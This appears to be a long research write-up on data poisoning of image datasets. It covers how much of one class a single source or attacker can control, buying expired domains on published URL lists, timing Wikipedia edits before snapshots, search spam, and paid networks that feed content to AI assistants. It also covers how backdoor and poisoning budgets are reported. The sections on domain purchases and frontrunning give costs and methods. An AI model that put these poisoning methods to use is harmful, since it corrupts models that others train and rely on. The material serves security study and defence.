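1. Load the addresses and captions into a database and make the captions searchable.
2. Extract the host name from each address into its own column, and trim it to a domain.
3. Search for the class name and any narrower terms, such as "whippet" for dogs.
4. Look through a sample of the matches, since a search for "dog" will also find hot dogs.
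5. Count the remaining matches by domain and divide by their total.

An ordinary computer can group the images by website, since Willison's database of 12 million images took up just under 4 gigabytes. Grouping them by account is harder because the image addresses often don't identify the account, so it requires a dataset that records who uploaded each picture.

The count should come after any automatic filtering. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) ran CommonPool through a common filter that uses the model CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption. About 30% of the images passed. The pass rate for stock photo sites was 20 percentage points higher than for any other category, so these sites will make up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the raw list.

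Captions can also reveal copies. The LAION-Aesthetics sample has 6,292 images from the art site ArtStation and another 2,740 on other sites, such as Pinterest, whose captions mention ArtStation. ArtStation can't alter those copies. But if an artist posted a poisoned image on ArtStation before the data was collected, other people might have copied it to Pinterest, so poisoned images can spread beyond the sites that their maker controls.

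### How much one contributor supplies

The best figures broken down by both class and account are for videos. *The YLI-MED Corpus* (2015) describes a set of Flickr videos sorted into ten kinds of event. The ten most prolific accounts supplied 5.8% of the videos in the collection from which this set was drawn. Within a single class, that class's top ten accounts supplied between 18% (feeding an animal by hand) and 38% (landing a fish). The gap is partly due to small classes, since any ten accounts that contribute to a class of 143 videos must supply at least 7% of it.

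These shares would have been higher if the team had not limited how many videos it took from prolific users. For skateboard, snowboard and surfing tricks, the team also released a pool of 211 videos that includes the ones it had left out. One account supplied 63 videos, or 30% of the pool, and ten accounts supplied 78.7%. The pool excludes 94 videos reserved for testing. Adding them back would lower the top account's share to about a fifth, which is still higher than the 14% that the largest source supplied for dog.

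Wildlife records can be just as lopsided. *Citizen science data as a tool for monitoring moss diversity in Poland* (Latoszewski, Świsłowski and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,451 iNaturalist records from 1,117 people. One person supplied 20.2% of them and twelve supplied 65.5%. Within individual regions, the top observer's share ranged from 7.5% to 74.1% and averaged 41.6%. *Citizen science initiatives document biodiversity baselines at an urban lake* found that the top observer supplied 35% of 787 verified records from a single lake in Iowa.

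The figures make it plausible that one enthusiast could supply a fifth or more of the images in a class for an obscure species, though they are for regions rather than image classes and concern moss, which few people photograph. A single account's share is likely to be far smaller for dogs or trucks, because thousands of people post pictures of them.

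## When one attacker controls many sources

For nine of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, no source supplied as much as 10% of the first 100 Google Images results. An attacker could still reach 10% of one of those classes by controlling several sources, because the attacker's share is the sum of the shares of those sources. Someone with eleven websites that each supply 1% of the frog pictures controls 11% of the class, more than double the share of the largest single frog source. A count by website would list the eleven as small, unrelated sources.

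How hard it is to control many sources depends on how the dataset builder collects the images. If the dataset is a published list of addresses, an attacker can buy websites already on it, and researchers have estimated what this costs. If the builder runs a new search, the attacker has to get many pages into the results. Most of the evidence on searches comes from studies of spammers trying to attract customers rather than poison training data.

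### Buying websites that are already on a list

With a live search, a poisoner has to guess when the builder will search and which results they will keep. A published list removes this guesswork because maintainers rarely change it after release. If an attacker owns a website on the list, every later download will request that site's pictures from the attacker's server, whenever it happens.

Domain names on these lists regularly come up for sale. If the holder stops paying for the registration, anyone can take over the name and every image address under it. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens, assuming an attacker with little skill or money.

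They used two data centres to look up every domain in ten lists, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar offered it for sale that August, excluding names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000. The table below includes three lists from 2023, which they added later. The figures in its last two columns are minimums.

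| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | – |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | – |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
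| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Between 0.09% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest lists. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control between 0.01% and 0.61% of a dataset. This range comes from the paper's table. The paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, but the table is the better source because it has a figure for each dataset and its range is lower at both ends.

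At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought domains hosting at least 0.01% of the images in any of these datasets, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

These are many pictures but a small share of each dataset. Even an attacker who bought every expired domain would control at most 6.48% of any dataset, and usually less than 2%. A purchase like this would give the attacker far less than a tenth of a typical class. By comparison, the largest source for "dog" supplied 14% of that label's results.

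An attacker who buys 0.32% of PubFig, about 190 pictures, could control a much larger share of one person's pictures. The 0.32% is an average over all the people in the dataset, so the attacker must hold at least that share of some person's pictures and could hold far more. Spread over everyone, 190 pictures would be a tiny part of the dataset, but 100 pictures of one person might be a substantial part of that person's class. Attackers can aim for this by choosing domains by caption instead of by price per image. Carlini and colleagues don't break their figures down by class, so the most that $1,000 could buy of any one class is unknown.

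### Who would receive the poisons

Buying a domain does not affect copies of a dataset that people have already downloaded. To count new downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. For a year from August 2022, they logged about 15 million requests a month.

About 77% of this traffic carried a browser label built into img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such lists, so most of it probably came from people fetching a dataset. To filter out web crawlers and other visitors, the researchers counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of that address's requests to the domains also had to be for that dataset. This rule misses anyone who spreads a download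 over several machines, but the researchers still counted between 2 and 29 downloads a month for the datasets with a figure in the paper's table. The table has no figure for Conceptual 12M. The number above, more than 33, comes from the slides of a talk on the work by Carlini and colleagues.

Over six months, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They sent an error message in place of every picture.

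People rarely download the biggest lists in full, because they mostly use them to make smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, comes almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. A poisoned image at an address in LAION-2B-en could therefore reach people who never download the full list, and the monthly counts don't include those people.

The paper's reviewers at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where users don't check downloaded files against hashes (short fingerprints) of the original images. The authors replied that this was true of every large dataset of the past decade. Both points seem right, since the weakness is easy to fix in principle but hardly anyone had fixed it at the time.

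### No sign of a real attack

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already done this. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the list was published and now served different pictures.

For CC-3M, the original images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, only one matched the pattern, and it belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. An exact file comparison flagged two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily and re-encoded their images.

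For LAION-400M, the researchers compared the original release with their own downloads from April and August 2022. This check was weaker because nobody had kept the original files, only a numerical summary of each image made by CLIP. Judging by these summaries, about 175 million images, more than two fifths of the dataset, had changed by April. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

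This is decent evidence that, up to 2022, nobody had bought a large number of listed domains and crudely swapped the pictures. It is weaker evidence against subtle attacks. Slight changes to the pixels might barely change an image's CLIP summary, and a search for domains with new owners would miss a poisoner who had owned the site all along or hacked it. With so many innocent changes, a few thousand malicious ones would be easy to overlook.

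### A test on ten ImageNet labels

The same paper includes the most direct test of whether a cheap purchase can affect one class. Carlini and colleagues chose ten ImageNet labels, each of which appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap expired domains. For a label such as "apple", they took 1,000 of the matching entries and picked one unrelated picture that a model wouldn't normally classify as an apple. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images with that picture and left the captions unchanged. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

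They then trained a CLIP model on the altered copy. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and represents both as lists of numbers so that a picture ends up close to text that describes it. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained the model specifically on those classes. The model gave the intended wrong label to six of the ten chosen pictures.

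To save money, the researchers used the same training run to test a second set of attacks, which aimed to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack again used 1,000 poisons, and about 90% of the attacks worked. The training data for this one model therefore contained about 20,000 poisons from 20 separate attacks, or 0.005% of the dataset.

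Each attack on its own poisoned 1,000 of the dataset's 408 million entries, or about 0.00025%. (The paper's appendix misprints this as 0.000025%.) The attacker's share of the "apple" class could be much larger. If one LAION-400M caption in 2,000 contains the word "apple", there are about 204,000 such entries, and 1,000 poisons are about 0.5% of them. The real class shares are unknown because the paper doesn't report how many captions contain each label.

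The most useful result for estimating a poisoning budget is that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of 1,000 pictures for each of ten chosen labels without owning a major image site. This probably required many small domains, although the paper doesn't give the number. The researchers picked labels with enough matching captions, so the result may not hold for an obscure species of bird. They don't say how many of the 1,000 ImageNet labels would have qualified.

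The 60% is harder to apply to an ordinary image classifier, for several reasons:

- The captions were fixed and nobody checked them against the new pictures. An unrelated picture with "apple" in its caption is a mislabelled image, which human reviewers like ImageNet's would probably reject. This was not a clean-label attack.
- All 1,000 poisons for a label were the same picture. A builder who removed duplicates after downloading would have kept one.
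- CLIP learns from free text and has no fixed list of classes. A supervised classifier, which learns one label per image, might need more poisons or fewer.
- Six successes in ten trials is a rough measurement. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and here they shared a single trained model.

### Pages that anyone can edit

Some sites let one person alter many pages without owning any of them. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, and some image lists include many pictures from its articles. Developers train models on copies of Wikipedia that come out twice a month. If a malicious edit is live when the copying process reaches the article, it stays in that copy for good, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes.

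Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Without making any edits themselves, they used the public edit history to estimate how closely an attacker could predict the copying time, and found that most predictions were within about 30 minutes. They combined these predictions with the time volunteers take to undo bad edits and estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the copy. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

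The 6.5% is a success rate per edit, so an attacker would have to try to edit every article to poison that share of Wikipedia. The researchers acknowledge that edit limits and bans would prevent this. The estimate also covers only article text, and nobody appears to have repeated it for images. Wikipedia would also be only one source for a class that draws its images from many.

### Filling the results of a live search

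When there is no list to read, an attacker has to get pages into the search results before the builder searches. Spammers have done this on a large scale, and studies that measured it show that counting websites can be badly misleading when one attacker controls many of them.

In *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin ran 218 drug-related Google searches a day for nine months in 2010 and 2011 and collected the top 64 results for each. About a third of the results came from more than 7,000 hacked websites that sent visitors to online pharmacies. The researchers scored each hacked site by how often it appeared, giving more weight to higher positions. The highest-scoring site, unm.edu, had only 2% of the total score.

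By that measure, no single website had a large share of the results. But Leontiadis and colleagues also followed the redirects, and 96% of the hacked domains they found in the first six months belonged to one connected network. They caution that the network may not be one criminal organisation, since separate advertisers could share the same go-betweens. The largest share of the results that any one party controlled could therefore have been anywhere from a small fraction to nearly a third.

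A follow-up, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014), found that 38.8% of 1.6 million results between late 2010 and September 2013 redirected visitors in this way. The daily figure ranged from 8.7% to 61.7%. Redirects were the most common type of result even for innocent queries such as "prozac side effects", which matters because a dataset builder's queries are innocent too. A Google ranking change in February 2011 reduced the redirects slightly, but they were rising sharply again by May.

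Neither study could measure one attacker's share. The closest measurement is in *Search + Seizure*, where Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods. For each of 16 brands or product types, they ran 100 Google searches a day for eight months and collected the top 100 results from each search, or up to 10,000 results a day. They then used patterns in the pages' code to group them into campaigns. This method was right for 86.8% of the pages they tested it on.

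On 1 December 2013, 34.6% of the search results for Beats by Dre headphones led to counterfeit shops. A single campaign was behind 53.8% of those, or 18.6% of all the results, which is more than the largest source had for "dog". The campaign used 926 intermediate websites during the study. If all of them were in the results that day, they averaged about two of the 10,000 places each, or 0.02%. A count by website would not have shown that one party held nearly a fifth of the results.

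However, Wang and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of websites in a campaign and its success. One campaign with 95 websites kept its place in the headphone results alongside rivals with several hundred.

How likely is this to happen to a class such as "frog"? Several details suggest it is much less likely:

- Spammers go where the money is. At their worst, the results for five of the 16 brands and product types were 31% to 42% poisoned, but golf equipment and Clarisonic, a less heavily targeted brand, never got much above 1%. Pictures of frogs sell very little.
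- The campaigns came in bursts. The one with nearly a fifth of the headphone results did most of its work in 24 days, and the average for all campaigns was 51 days. A builder who searched at another time would have missed it.
- The results were web pages. A page that ranks well for "cheap headphones" doesn't necessarily put a picture into an image search.

However, spam was more common further down the results. At its peak, it made up 23% of the top 10 results for the headphones and 37% of the top 100. Most people never look past the first page, but a dataset builder who saves 100 results per query also collects the spam on later pages.

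Other studies also suggest that these operations are large, but they don't report any one attacker's share of the results. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues) describes one attack that affected more than 5,000 web domains. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique that doesn't require spammers to keep control of a hacked site. Spammers had used it to place advertising text in search results under the names of tens of thousands of respected websites, and it worked on all four search engines in the study. However, it gives spammers no control over the pictures on those websites.

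### Image search itself

The best-documented case of spam in image search is from 2011. According to Krebs on Security (2011), attackers hacked websites and filled them with automatically generated pages about popular searches, with relevant pictures taken from other sites. Anyone who clicked on one of these pictures in Google Images landed on a page that tried to sell them fake antivirus software.

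Denis Sinegubko, a malware researcher, estimated that more than 5,000 hacked sites had about 1,000 fake pages each. On one of them, a little-known Croatian site, Google began indexing the fake pages the day after the hack and had indexed more than 27,200 five weeks later. Krebs on Security reported that most of the pictures in a search for one album's cover led to malicious sites. Computerwoche's *Attackers use Google Image Search to distribute malware* quotes Sinegubko as finding malicious results on the first page of about 90% of the affected searches.

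This case shows that obscure websites could once fill image results within days, which a poisoner without a well-known site would need to do. It doesn't show that the attackers controlled the images, because some of their pages loaded images directly from other people's servers, and a program that downloaded those would have got the genuine files. The case can't be used to set a percentage, because nobody measured the attackers' share across a wide range of searches and Google was already working on the problem at the time.

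AI-generated pictures are a more recent example. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) describes a screenshot in which 11 of 15 Google Images results for "baby peacock" were AI-made. PetaPixel's staff tried the search and also got several AI images, some from articles debunking the pictures.

Eleven out of 15 is 73%, far above any share in the CIFAR-10 count, but there is no reason to think one person was behind it. PetaPixel traced the pictures to a video whose maker had clearly marked it as AI. Another user reposted it as real, and it spread. The maker had no control over the sites that copied it. A poisoned picture could spread in the same way, but only if other people liked it enough to copy it. This is also only one search, and it became news because the result was so striking.

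Many unconnected people can together produce a large amount of AI-made material, so the total doesn't show how much one attacker could control. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search tools cite, classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Those pages came from 1,754 domains, and about two thirds of the domains had only one such page.

### One operation behind thousands of accounts

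The clearest recent example of one operation with many small sources comes from China, where companies pay to have AI assistants recommend their products. For *GEOHunter* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a firm that sells this service. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients and for signs of coordination, such as copied titles or several accounts posting about the same little-known brand within a day of each other.

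This led the researchers to 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with 466,357 articles that they classed as paid promotion. The accounts posed as experts or news outlets, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, they had a median of nine followers. In a check of Bilibili accounts, about 92% of those the method had assigned to the network seemed to belong to it.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, for advice on the kinds of product that the network promoted. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages that the assistants cited and the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure includes only pages by accounts the researchers had identified. They estimate that they had found about two thirds of the accounts that their Bilibili searches could reach. The higher figure includes every page that named the client, so it includes some genuine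 coverage.

The share could be much higher for a single topic. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant to rank road bike brands, 51 of the 98 references for its answers had titles containing the promoted brand or a slogan from its campaign.

These are text articles, and the researchers chose questions that they knew the network had targeted, so the percentages don't carry over to a typical image class. But the same counting problem applies to images. Counting by platform would have lumped the network together with millions of ordinary users, and counting by account would have produced a long list of tiny sources. Tang and colleagues found the network only because they looked for accounts that behaved alike. No one appears to have searched the sources of an image class this way, so the largest share in a published count is only a lower bound on what one party could control, and the upper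 bound is unknown.

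## Converting a share of one class into a share of the dataset

Counting sources gives an attacker's share of one class, but most papers on poisoning state the budget as a share of the whole training set. On ImageNet, one figure is about a thousand times the other, so a reader has to convert before comparing them. The conversion needs only the sizes of the class and the dataset:

dataset share = class share × (images in the class ÷ images in the dataset)

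When a dataset has K classes of equal size, each class is 1/K of the dataset and the formula is shorter:

dataset share = class share ÷ K

To go the other way, multiply the dataset share by K.

### The ceiling for an attack on one class

An attacker who alters every image in a class has a class share of 100% and a dataset share of 1/K. This maximum dataset share is 10% for CIFAR-10, 0.5% for TinyImageNet (200 classes), and 0.1% for the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

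Readers can use the ceiling to quickly check published poisoning budgets. For example, an attack that alters only one class can't poison 1% of ImageNet, because that would be 12,812 images and no class has more than 1,300.

An attacker who adds new images can exceed the ceiling, because each one enlarges the class. But if the builder keeps a fixed number of images per class, as in CIFAR-10, each poisoned image replaces another and the ceiling applies.

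### A tenth of one class in a thousand

Schwarzschild and colleagues use this conversion to argue that an attacker limited to one class may reach only a very small part of a dataset. In a problem with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, 10% of a class is only 0.01% of the data, which they call far smaller than the percentages in the poisoning literature. For ImageNet, that is at most 130 of about 1.28 million images.

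The arithmetic is right, but the percentage is so small mainly because there are 999 other classes. Suppose a dataset is half dogs and half cats, and an attacker holds 10% of the dog pictures, or 5% of the dataset. The builder then adds 998 more classes of the same size. The attacker's share of the dataset drops to 0.01%, although they still hold 10% of the dog pictures. The extra classes might make the attack harder or easier, but it would take an experiment to find out.

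The comparison with the literature is also out of date. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 poisons in its main CIFAR-10 test, or 0.04% of the training set, and a single poison, or 0.002%, in another test.

The argument is more useful as a criticism of papers that let an attacker confined to one class poison what looks like a modest share of a large dataset, because 0.1% of ImageNet can be an entire class.

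### Small percentages that are most of a class

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a triggerless, clean-label attack on ImageNet that alters "only 0.1%" of the training images, or 1,281 images. As in *Poison Frogs*, all the poisons come from one class, so the attacker must alter 98.5% of that class even if it is one of the largest. The smallest class has only 732 images and couldn't supply enough. In one of the paper's examples, the poisons are Labrador retrievers, so an attacker would need to control nearly every Labrador image in the dataset.

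Their lowest ImageNet budget, 0.05% of the dataset, is still about half of an average class. On CIFAR-10 they mostly use 1%, which is 10% of a class, but to test whether filters can pick out the poisons, they use 4%, or 40% of a class.

Yang and colleagues are clearer about this, because they report both shares for each of their four datasets. But for IN-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, their abstract gives only the share of the whole dataset, "a global poisoning rate of only 0.4%". This is 520 images, or 40% of the 1,300 in the poisoned class. Their 20 CIFAR-10 poisons are also 0.4%, but of one class.

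The share of a class that a poisoner controls depends on how the dataset is divided into classes. Yang and colleagues also use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they sort into eight classes by whether the person is smiling, has a slightly open mouth and wears heavy makeup. They poison 20 images in a class of 46,088, or about 0.04%. But CelebA also records who is in each picture, and *A degree of image identification at sub-human scales could be possible* (2023) gives its size as 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. If each person were a class, as in a face recognition system, 20 images would be about the size of an entire average class.

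### The benchmark's budgets as class shares

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues has the same problem. The attacker can poison a tenth of one class in its CIFAR-10 tests and half of one class in its TinyImageNet tests.

| Test | Training images | Images per class | Poisons | Dataset share | Class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, further training of an existing model | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 1% | 10% |
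| CIFAR-10, training from scratch | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, further training of an existing model | 50,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.5% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, training from scratch | 100,000 | 500 | 250 | 0.25% | 50% |

The TinyImageNet attacker can poison a smaller share of the dataset than the CIFAR-10 attacker, but five times as large a share of the class. That share is half the class, whereas the five largest sources in the Google Images count together supplied at most 36% of any label.

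In an additional experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeat the first test in the table with 50, 100 and 250 poisons (20%, 40% and 100% of the class) while keeping the dataset the same size. With 250 poisons, the attacker has altered every image in the class, and the dataset share reaches the 10% ceiling. When they reproduce an older backdoor attack on the full CIFAR-10 training set, they use 800 poisons, or 16% of a class.

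Other TinyImageNet budgets are closer to what one source might supply. The 0.05% budget in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* is 50 images, or 10% of a class if all 50 are in the same class.

### What papers mean by "poisoning rate"

Converting a published figure requires knowing what it is a share of, and this varies between papers. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines "poison-rate" as the percentage of one class's images that the attacker replaces, and "effective-poisoning-rate" as the corresponding percentage of the whole training set.

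*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) takes all its poisons from one class but calculates the poisoning rate by dividing their number by the size of the whole training set. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) divides the number of poisons by the number of images outside the attacker's target class. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper about defending against backdoors, treats the poisons as images added to the dataset and includes them in the total.

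The table shows how many poisons a "1% poisoning rate" would mean under each definition.

| The rate is a share of | Poisons in CIFAR-10 | Poisons in ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| The images in one class | 50 | 13 |
| All training images | 500 | 12,812 |
| All training images outside one class | 450 | 12,799 |
| All training images plus the added poisons | 505 | 12,941 |

The last three definitions give similar numbers, so the main question is whether the rate refers to one class or to the whole dataset. Mistaking one for the other changes the calculated number of poisons tenfold on CIFAR-10 and a thousandfold on ImageNet.

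### Attacks that relabel images

Some published budgets are higher than 1/K because the attacker takes images from several classes and changes their labels. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, select images at random from the whole training set, add a trigger to each and relabel them all as one class. They test this on 0.5%, 1% and 5% of the training set.

5% of TinyImageNet is 5,000 images, but each class has only 500. After the attack, the chosen class would contain about 5,475 images, 91% of them poisons. Even the lowest rate would roughly double the class's size. A dataset builder who counted the images in each class would notice that something was wrong.

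Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, test poisoning rates of up to 20%. They use 8,000 training images from each of two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In their backdoor attack, they put a white square on images from nine classes and relabel them as the tenth. Their description could mean 20% of all 8,000 images or 20% of those outside the tenth class. The attacker would relabel 1,600 images in the first case, twice as many as an average class contains, and about 1,440 in the second.

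They also test label flipping at the same rates, taking images from every class and giving them random wrong labels. When an attacker spreads poisons evenly over all the classes like this, the poisoned share of each class equals the poisoned share of the dataset, and the 1/K ceiling doesn't apply.

These experiments show how a model reacts to heavy poisoning, but 20% is a poor guide to how much someone could poison by putting pictures on the web. An attacker who bought every expired domain on any one of the lists that Carlini and colleagues examined would have controlled less than a third of that share, and would have had no control over the labels.

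Relabelling makes the phrase "share of the class" ambiguous too, because the images leave one class and join another. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simple case with two equal classes, in which the attacker adds a trigger to some images of one class and gives them the other label. Suppose there are 100 images in each class and the attacker relabels 10:

- The poisons are 10% of the class they came from.
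- They are 5% of the dataset.
- They are 9.1% of the class they joined, which now has 110 images.

All three percentages are correct. The first is the most useful for judging access because it reflects how many images from one class the attacker had to obtain.

### Classes of different sizes

Dividing by K works only when the classes are about the same size. Truong and colleagues train on photographs of five kinds of flower, with class sizes ranging from 675 (sunflowers) to 980 (dandelions). Ten percent of a class is 1.7% of the dataset for sunflowers and roughly 2.5% for dandelions, whereas dividing by five gives 2% for every class.

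The error is larger for the eight CelebA classes. The class that Yang and colleagues poison has 28.3% of the training images, so an attacker could poison up to 28.3% of the dataset through that class. Dividing by eight would give a maximum of 12.5%.

Rare classes can make the error much worse. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoor attacks on datasets with uneven class sizes, which it describes as normal in practice. For example, healthy cases in medical data may outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1. The paper measures imbalance as the ratio of the largest class to the smallest, and shrinks classes in standard datasets to produce ratios of up to 200. In one version, a single class stays large and the other nine shrink to the same small size.

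If CIFAR-10 had a ratio of 100 in this version, one class would have 5,000 images and the other nine would have 50 each, for a total of 5,450. Dividing by K would convert 10% of any class into 1% of the dataset, but the correct figures are very different:

- In the common class, 10% is 500 images, and 500 ÷ 5,450 is 9.2% of the dataset.
- In a rare class, 10% is 5 images, and 5 ÷ 5,450 is 0.09% of the dataset.

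A budget of 0.5% of the dataset is 27 images, which is about 0.5% of the common class but 54% of a rare one. Someone who supplied a fifth of a rare class, as the most active observer did in the Polish moss records, would have contributed 10 images, or 0.18% of the dataset. A limit on dataset share would therefore hardly constrain an attacker targeting rare classes.

Uneven classes also make it harder to compare experiments. Lin and colleagues take images from the rare classes and relabel them as the common class. In one MNIST experiment, they keep the number of poisons at 18 while raising the ratio of the common class's size to each rare class's size. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 18 poisons are 0.03% of the balanced version. At a ratio of 200, only about 6,300 images remain, and the same 18 poisons are about 0.3%. The attack worked better as the ratio rose, but the attacker's share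 of the dataset also grew about tenfold.

To deal with this, Lin and colleagues also ran comparisons with a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisons fell as the dataset shrank. The uneven datasets were still easier to attack. This is better evidence that the unevenness itself helps the attacker, because fewer poisons would normally weaken the attack.

### Conversion table

The table converts class shares of 5%, 10% and 14% into dataset shares for common datasets. The largest source's share in the Google Images count ranged from 5% to 14%, and 10% is the benchmark's budget for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the number of poisons, then the dataset share.

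| Dataset | Classes (K) | Images in the class | 5% of the class | 10% of the class | 14% of the class | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA in eight classes, poisoned class | 8 | 46,088 | 2,304 (1.4%) | 4,609 (2.8%) | 6,452 (4.0%) | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 (0.5%) | 500 (1%) | 700 (1.4%) | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 25 (0.05%) | 50 (0.1%) | 70 (0.14%) | 1% |
| IN-100, poisoned class | 100 | 1,300 | 65 (0.05%) | 130 (0.1%) | 182 (0.14%) | 1% |
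| TinyImageNet | 200 | 500 | 25 (0.025%) | 50 (0.05%) | 70 (0.07%) | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, competition version | 1,000 | 1,281 on average | 64 (0.005%) | 128 (0.01%) | 179 (0.014%) | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, full version in 2014 | 21,841 | 650 on average | 33 (0.0002%) | 65 (0.0005%) | 91 (0.0006%) | 0.005% |

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet both have 500 images per class, so an attacker needs the same number of images to control a given share of a class in either one. Those images make up twice as large a share of the dataset in CIFAR-100, which has half as many classes. For ImageNet, the average class size is enough for a rough estimate, but an estimate for a particular class should use that class's actual size.

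### What a paper should report

A paper can state its budget clearly in one sentence, such as "We altered 50 of the 500 training images in one TinyImageNet class, which is 10% of the class and 0.05% of the dataset." A full account would include:

1. *The poison count.* Percentages alone can hide whether the attacker needs 20 images or 2,000.

2. *The number of training images in the class and in the dataset.* These should be the numbers left after any filtering, without test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* gives a total of 1,431,167 images for the 2012 competition, but 150,000 of those are for validation and testing. Including them would make every dataset share about a tenth too low.

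3. *Both shares, with what each is a share of.* "Poisoning rate" is not enough by itself.

4. *The original class of the poisons and the label they end up with.* If these differ, the paper should also say how large the receiving class becomes.

5. *Whether the poisons replace clean images or join them.* Replacing all 500 images in a class gives a class share of 100%, while adding 500 poisons to them gives 50%.

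6. *The sizes of the other classes, if they are unequal.* The largest and smallest are the minimum.

7. *How the attacker could get that share of the class.* A count of the class's sources would be the best support.

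## Comparing a realistic share with what attacks have needed

In the Google Images count, the largest source supplied between 5% and 14% of each label's results. Whether that is enough for an attack depends on which measure of the budget matters. If it is the poison count, a large dataset offers little protection, because the attacker needs the same number of images however many clean ones the dataset contains. If it is the class share, the source's percentage can be compared directly with the share an attack needs. If it is the dataset share, an attacker limited to one ImageNet class is at a disadvantage, because the whole class is only 0.1% of the data.

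### Growing the dataset at a fixed share

In a 2021 experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept poisons at 1% of the dataset as it grew, from 5 poisons among 500 CIFAR-10 images to 500 among 50,000. The poisons' share of their class stayed at about 10%.

They ran four attacks, each in a set-up close to that of the paper that introduced it:

- *Feature collision* is the method Shafahi and colleagues used to make a network take an airplane for a frog.
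- *Convex polytope* is also triggerless. Its poisons surround the chosen image in the network's internal representation, so a boundary that takes in all the poisons takes in the image as well.
- *Clean-label backdoor* first disturbs each poison so that its real content is harder to recognise, then adds a small patch. The network learns to rely on the patch, which becomes the trigger.
- *Hidden-trigger backdoor* makes each poison resemble, in the internal representation, a picture that contains the trigger. The trigger itself never appears in the training data.

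The table gives the percentage of trials in which each attack succeeded.

| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 67% | 98% | 2% | 43% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
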